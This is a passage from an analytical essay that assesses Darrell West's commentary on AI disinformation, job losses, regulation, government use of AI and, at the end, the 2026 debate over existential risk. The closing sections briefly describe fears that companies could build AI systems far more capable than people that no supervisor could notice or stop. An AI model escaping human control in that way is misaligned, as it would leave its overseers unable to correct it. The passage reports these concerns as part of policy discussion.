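He also wanted laws requiring campaigns to tell voters when an advert used AI. Michigan's legislature had passed such a bill in November 2023, after its sponsor played a fake message from Biden that had taken about three minutes to make. West praised Minnesota for going further and penalising harm. Congress had passed neither kind of law, but he expected it to act "in the very near future", because both parties feared that opponents would use AI tools against them. He thought state laws would speed this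 up, because companies facing many different rules would ask Congress for a single standard. That is plausible, but those companies would also have good reason to ask for a weak standard.

Several of his other proposals rely on existing laws. At the book launch he said prosecutors could use defamation and consumer fraud laws, but that their offices lack people who can trace and prove online crime. He also argued that American courts have spent decades deciding which speech is too harmful to allow, and that the country should apply the same limits online. But American law protects a great deal of false political speech, so applying those limits online would leave many of his examples legal.

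West also cited European fines of up to 6 percent of a company's global revenue for letting disinformation spread. These fines come from the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. A platform does not break that law merely because a false story spreads on it.

West's most ambitious proposal was for international agreements, modelled on Cold War arms control, in which countries would promise not to attack each other's information systems. He conceded that they work only if both sides have a reason to enforce them. Nine months earlier, in an On Point episode, he had explained why Russia might not. If it could help elect American politicians who would cut off military aid to Ukraine, he said, "Putin wins the war." An agreement would also be hard to verify, because fake news sites are much easier to hide than missiles.

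Kamarck concentrated on making disinformation less profitable and suggested requiring social media users to register under their real names. Her main example shows the limits of real-name registration, because Alex Jones, the broadcaster who claimed that the murder of children at a Connecticut school was staged, lied under his own name. But the parents could sue him because they knew who he was, and the lawsuit revealed how much money he had made. Kamarck and West also supported teaching people to judge online information, and West wanted classes for adults as well as children. When a viewer asked whether such teaching reduces the spread of disinformation, Kamarck answered, "We don't know that yet."

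Nicol Turner Lee, West's TechTank co-host, spoke to Tenpas after him. She agreed that the tools were cheap and that local media had collapsed. Her 17-year-old daughter, she said, had recorded her saying "hi" and used the clip to fake a call excusing herself from school. But Turner Lee focused more on which voters the fakes reach and who delivers them. She worried about fake calls that seem to come from a pastor or neighbour, about campaigns to discourage black voters, and about Spanish speakers who get most of their news from social media. She said foreign governments increasingly work through Americans, which makes their campaigns harder to detect.

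She wanted money for election offices to check facts and publish information in several languages, and she wanted online political adverts to meet the disclosure rules that apply offline. She favoured digital watermarks to identify AI-generated material, and a label as familiar as the energy rating on a dishwasher. Unlike West, she pointed out that the draft laws exempt satire, so a political lie can circulate as a joke. She was also kinder to the platforms than he was, and credited them with reporting more openly on what they remove. Asked how nervous she was about democracy's future on a scale of 1 to 10, she said 7 or 8. West wouldn't settle on a number. He was worried about the coming election but optimistic about the longer term, because people had learned about the danger in 2024.

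### What happened in 2024

The election was not as close as West had feared. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, the three states that would have made Harris president, by about 230,000 votes combined.

The Hill's *Disinformation from adversaries and Americans swamped 2024 election* described a new high in foreign influence efforts and in false claims by Americans, including Trump. But the Munich Security Conference, reviewing a year in which more than 60 countries voted, judged the impact of AI disinformation negligible. It attributed this partly to the technology's shortcomings and how people consume information and vote, and partly to new laws, companies' self-imposed rules and campaign norms on AI. West was therefore wrong to suggest that online "virtually anything goes", though some of the measures he supported may have helped prevent the harm he predicted.

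Axios' *Measuring disinformation in elections is becoming outdated* (2024) quoted one specialist who called foreign disinformation around election day "a nothing burger" but added that preparation can produce a quiet result. Another pointed out that the important races were settled on election night or shortly after, which left less time for rumours than a disputed count lasting weeks would have.

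Two days after the 2024 election, in Brookings' *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024), West argued that false claims had shaped how voters saw the candidates and the issues, though he accepted that inflation, immigration and dissatisfaction with Biden helped Trump win. His main evidence was that public opinion did not match official statistics on the economy, the border and crime. That gap has other possible causes, since someone whose groceries cost much more than in 2020 can be angry about the economy without believing anything false.

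He also overstated a statistic when he wrote that native-born Americans commit crimes at three times the rate of immigrants. He gave figures of about 1,100 crimes per 100,000 people for the native-born, 800 for legal immigrants and 400 for undocumented immigrants. The native-born rate is therefore nearly three times the rate for undocumented immigrants but less than one and a half times the rate for legal immigrants.

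Most of the falsehoods he listed, such as the stories about pets and hurricane relief money going to undocumented immigrants, were ordinary rumours that politicians and influencers repeated. They support his book's argument about networks and people's willingness to believe better than they support his warnings about deepfakes. The Munich Security Conference nevertheless expected the risk from AI to grow, partly because AI is getting better at persuasion. A chatbot that argues well could change a voter's mind without faking anything, and neither watermarks nor counting the fingers in an image would help against that.

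## Jobs, regulation and catastrophic risk, 2025 and 2026

After the 2024 election, West's interviews returned to the future of work. On 9 November 2025 he spoke to the CNN presenter Sara Sidner about a new Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The transcript is on West's website, InsidePolitics.org.

Under the bill, as CNN (2025) described it, large companies and government agencies would report every three months on how AI had affected their workforce, including new hires, layoffs and displaced jobs. The Labor Department would add up the reports and publish the totals. West applauded the senators and said the country needed better information about AI's effect on jobs.

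Deciding which job losses AI caused is difficult. Suppose an insurer loses customers, lays off 200 claims clerks and gives their remaining work to software. It could honestly blame AI for all 200 layoffs or none of them. A company that wants to impress investors may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while one that fears bad publicity may play down AI's role. Regular reports from the same employers could still reveal a trend, but West did not discuss how anyone would check them.

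West said that at several technology companies a third or more of the people laid off were software engineers and coders, and that the companies had cited AI as the reason. He did not name the companies. Ten days earlier, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that AI was not yet the reason for the company's cut of 14,000 office jobs.

The bill had evidently not taken effect by 23 July 2026, when West and Nicol Turner Lee complained in Brookings' *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development* (2026) that federal agencies still lacked public data on how new technology affects hiring and firing. They also wanted to know how quickly firms adopt AI and how many replace permanent staff with temporary workers or contractors. They wrote that companies hold much of this information but rarely release it to researchers.

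### Which jobs, and how fast

West told CNN that AI was already replacing routine and administrative workers, especially in entry-level jobs, and that professionals would be next. He said AI can find relevant past cases, which is much of a lawyer's work, and can review literature and analyse data, which is much of an academic's. He no longer considered coding a safe career, and he expected taxi and ride-share drivers to be at risk a little later. Waymo's growth makes the forecast about drivers look reasonable, though the number of rides doesn't show how many drivers lost work.

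West was too quick to conclude that jobs are at risk because AI can do some of their tasks. On CNN he again named radiologists as being at risk, yet in 2025 American hospitals were struggling to recruit enough of them. Radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and faster readings can lead doctors to order more scans. Similarly, lawyers who can research a case more cheaply may take on clients who could not afford them before.

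His warning about entry-level jobs was stronger, because a junior employee may do mostly routine tasks. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reported that companies were slowing entry-level hiring and citing AI, and that young graduates were suffering most. This evidence also depends on the companies' own explanations.

By July 2026 West sounded calmer. He and Turner Lee wrote that the impact on jobs would probably be "more gradual" than the public feared, and that researchers disagreed widely about its size and speed. But they also warned of "catastrophic job losses" if companies did not invest in training. A week later, in Brookings' *Organizations will need AI and robot relations departments* (2026), West saw "a real risk" that unemployment would rise and cause social unrest. These statements are compatible if AI quickly hurts people at the start of their careers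 while the economy as a whole changes slowly. He gave no figures or dates, so it is hard to say what employment statistics would prove him wrong.

On TechTank that June, Beth Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, gave West a good reason to expect gradual change. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, built an algorithm that predicts which hospital patients will get worse. Noveck said it was very promising but that the company was struggling to decide whether to give it to nurses or doctors, and at what point in a patient's care. If every employer has to settle questions like these, AI will change jobs more slowly than its abilities improve.

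West's article on robot relations is partly about this problem. He expects employers to need people to manage AI agents and supervise "cobots", robots that work alongside people. He also wants a counterpart to the human resources department to handle complaints that an algorithm is unfair or that someone's pay doesn't reflect their work with robots. These new jobs are plausible, but West did not estimate how many there would be. One person managing 50 agents may replace many more clerks than the new department employs.

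Most of his remedies were the same as in 2018. He again suggested a 30-hour week, basic income, lifelong learning and payment for parents and carers, and added payment for artists. He wrote that an advantage of paying for such activities is that it would keep unemployment at "more politically acceptable levels". This is candid but not very reassuring, because someone who loses an $80,000 job and then receives a small allowance for looking after a parent might no longer count as unemployed but would be much poorer.

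The new item was a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns. In 2018 West had left open who would pay for all this. A fund that owned shares in the companies profiting from AI could help, because the government could spend the dividends on benefits. West mentioned such funds only as a way to handle public investment, and did not say how large one would have to be.

In Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses*, West said employers should pay to retrain their own staff, and governments should consider larger tax credits for businesses that retrain the people they lay off. He also returned to the contractor problem from his 2021 podcast, asking for clearer rules so that people who work full time for technology companies get health, retirement and disability benefits. With Turner Lee, he compared adult education to high school, which taxpayers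 eventually agreed to fund.

West and Turner Lee admitted that some existing training programmes have poor placement rates. They preferred schemes that guarantee a job at the end and certificates that employers accept in other regions. Their examples came from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all of which donate to Brookings. The article disclosed the donations and said they had not influenced its conclusions. Some of the schemes train electricians, plumbers and pipefitters to build data centres. These trades are useful and short of workers, but a junior lawyer is unlikely to move into them, and far fewer builders are needed once a data centre is finished.

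### "It'll be too late"

West usually asks the questions on TechTank, but on 2 February 2026 both hosts gave their opinions about the year ahead. Turner Lee and West (2026) began *Tech outlooks for 2026* with President Trump's executive order limiting the states' power to regulate AI. Turner Lee objected that the White House was restraining the states while doing nothing to protect consumers. She added that states that refused to comply might lose federal money for broadband.

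West thought the order was narrower than many people realised. He said it exempted local permits for data centres, land-use rules and the social media laws that several conservative states had passed, probably because Trump expected challenges in court. Even so, he saw it as part of an attempt to "repeal federalism", along with sending the National Guard into cities and withdrawing grants from states that had not supported Trump.

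West worried most about delay. If the states could not regulate AI for three or five years, he said, "It'll be too late", because people would be using AI in everything they did online and regulation would be almost impossible.

This is hard to reconcile with the seat belt example he gave Acemoglu in 2022, which showed that lawmakers can still regulate a technology everyone depends on. West could reply that AI is spreading much faster, and that companies will fight harder against rules once their profits depend on breaking them. That is reasonable, but close to Acemoglu's warning that societies sometimes fail to adjust.

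The hosts then discussed Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to alter photographs of women so that they appeared undressed. Turner Lee expected the outrage to lead Congress to act. West said that people were using such tools to shame prominent women and that Britain and the European Union had opened investigations. He dismissed the company's defence that it complied with the law, because no national law prohibited the practice and only a few states, such as Minnesota, had laws against it.

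He was wrong about the national law, because in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. He also seems to have underestimated the states, since Noveck told him four months later that 49 of them had some kind of rule against deepfakes. His complaint is stronger when applied to companies that only supply the software for making these images, which the Act may not cover because the federal crime is publishing them.

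West and Turner Lee agreed that the country needed a national privacy law, though West said it would not solve all the problems they had raised. He was more hopeful about New York City. He expected its new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to call for more transparency and disclosure from technology companies, with advice from Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. He thought the city might also act on bias and privacy. He thought a market this large could set the standard for the whole country, as he had said of California in 2022.

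New York can regulate what happens in its shops and flats, but it has much less influence over how a company in California trains a chatbot. West, who had just spoken to a New York radio station about facial recognition in shops, said on TechTank that shops should tell customers about it. The city has required such notices since 2021, so his question about how long shops keep the images was more useful. Turner Lee, whose forecast was more specific than West's, was almost certain that the city would scrutinise the algorithms landlords use to choose tenants, because housing had been central to Mamdani's campaign.

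### When the government is the user

West's remedies depend on government, but he also criticised how the government was using AI. In April 2025, he and Allison Stanger, a professor at Middlebury College, discussed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting project that Musk led, in *How DOGE is using AI in government* (West and Stanger, 2025). West cited press reports that DOGE staff had downloaded government data to their own servers, and said this created risks to privacy and security.

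Stanger made most of the argument. She said AI companies have nearly run out of public material to train on, so a company with live records of what people earn and spend would have an enormous advantage over its rivals. Musk owned an AI company. She accepted that agencies waste effort by keeping their data in separate systems, but said the separation prevents anyone from controlling all of it. West called some of her points great and asked whether centralising the data was a good idea, but didn't answer the question himself.

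He was more direct about disinformation. He had written about false claims that Social Security was a Ponzi scheme and that dead people were collecting benefits, and he thought these claims put the programme at risk. He also said that immigrants with green cards and valid student visas seemed to be losing their right to due process. He ended by saying that government could use AI in many positive ways.

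Facial recognition shows how his concerns had changed. In 2020 he worried about its mistakes on non-white faces. In February 2026 he said that immigration agents were filming people who protested against them, and that he feared the government would use facial recognition to identify the protesters and arrest or intimidate them. The better training photographs he recommended in 2020 would make that problem worse, because they would help the software identify protesters correctly. The remedy has to be a limit on how officials may use the software.

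West was more cheerful in June, when he and Noveck discussed her new book in *How technology can help save democracy* (West and Noveck, 2026). Noveck described how Brazil's Senate invites the public to suggest questions for its hearings. A small staff uses AI to group the suggestions and remove irrelevant ones, and she said senators now take the vast majority of their questions from the public. West loved the idea and said technology could be "part of the solution". He added that people lose faith in democracies that fail to solve problems, so better public services matter as well as better elections.

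He also said companies were not testing AI enough before releasing it "into the wild" and called for more testing. Noveck had just explained that testing before release is insufficient because a tool can give different answers when the company changes the AI model behind it, so somebody has to keep checking. She also said governments, which buy a great deal of software, could get companies to cooperate faster by writing testing and transparency into their contracts than by passing a law. West did not say who should do his tests or what should happen to a product that failed, but under Noveck's approach a government can at least refuse to buy it.

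### Existential risk in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, made AI safety headline news in early September 2026. TheWrap reported that he had resigned from Anthropic and said the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The fear is that companies will build systems far more capable than people and be unable to control those systems. PBS News Hour said in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that concern had "erupted across the tech world".

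Within a week, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made commitments on a possible slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, Hendrix (2026) described "a frenzy of headlines about AI safety" two weeks before the American and Chinese presidents planned to meet. Scholars at Brookings, West's institution, addressed the subject in *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026).

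The same month, West hosted a TechTank episode, Brookings' *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026). He discussed current proposals for making AI safe with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Galston, a Brookings scholar of politics. His choice of subject is not evidence that he had abandoned his 2022 view that superintelligence might be a worry "in 500 years", since a host may choose a topic only because his listeners are worried about it.

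In February of the same year, West said AI was accelerating so rapidly that the world would be completely different in three to five years. He was talking about how widely people would use AI, which is a separate question from whether anyone could control it. In July he wrote that companies would need staff to make sure robots were "doing what management requires". He was treating control as a supervisor's job. People who fear a catastrophe doubt that a supervisor could notice, or stop, a much more capable system.

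He also said in February, while discussing phones in schools, that bans on new technology had hardly ever worked because people find ways around them. The remark is a poor guide to what he would think of an AI slowdown, because a school has to watch hundreds of teenagers with phones, while only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI. Those companies also need huge data centres to do it.

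In the 2022 debate, West expected public anger to lead to new laws. There was public concern by 2026. Built In's *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America’s Next Political Fault Line* cited a September 2025 Pew survey in which about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Data centres had also become contentious, and West spoke to NPR about their possible effect on the midterm elections, according to Brookings.

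The White House responded with an accord that relied on the companies' sense of obligation. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the accord let AI companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The review boards that West and Allen urged companies to set up in 2020 had the same weakness.
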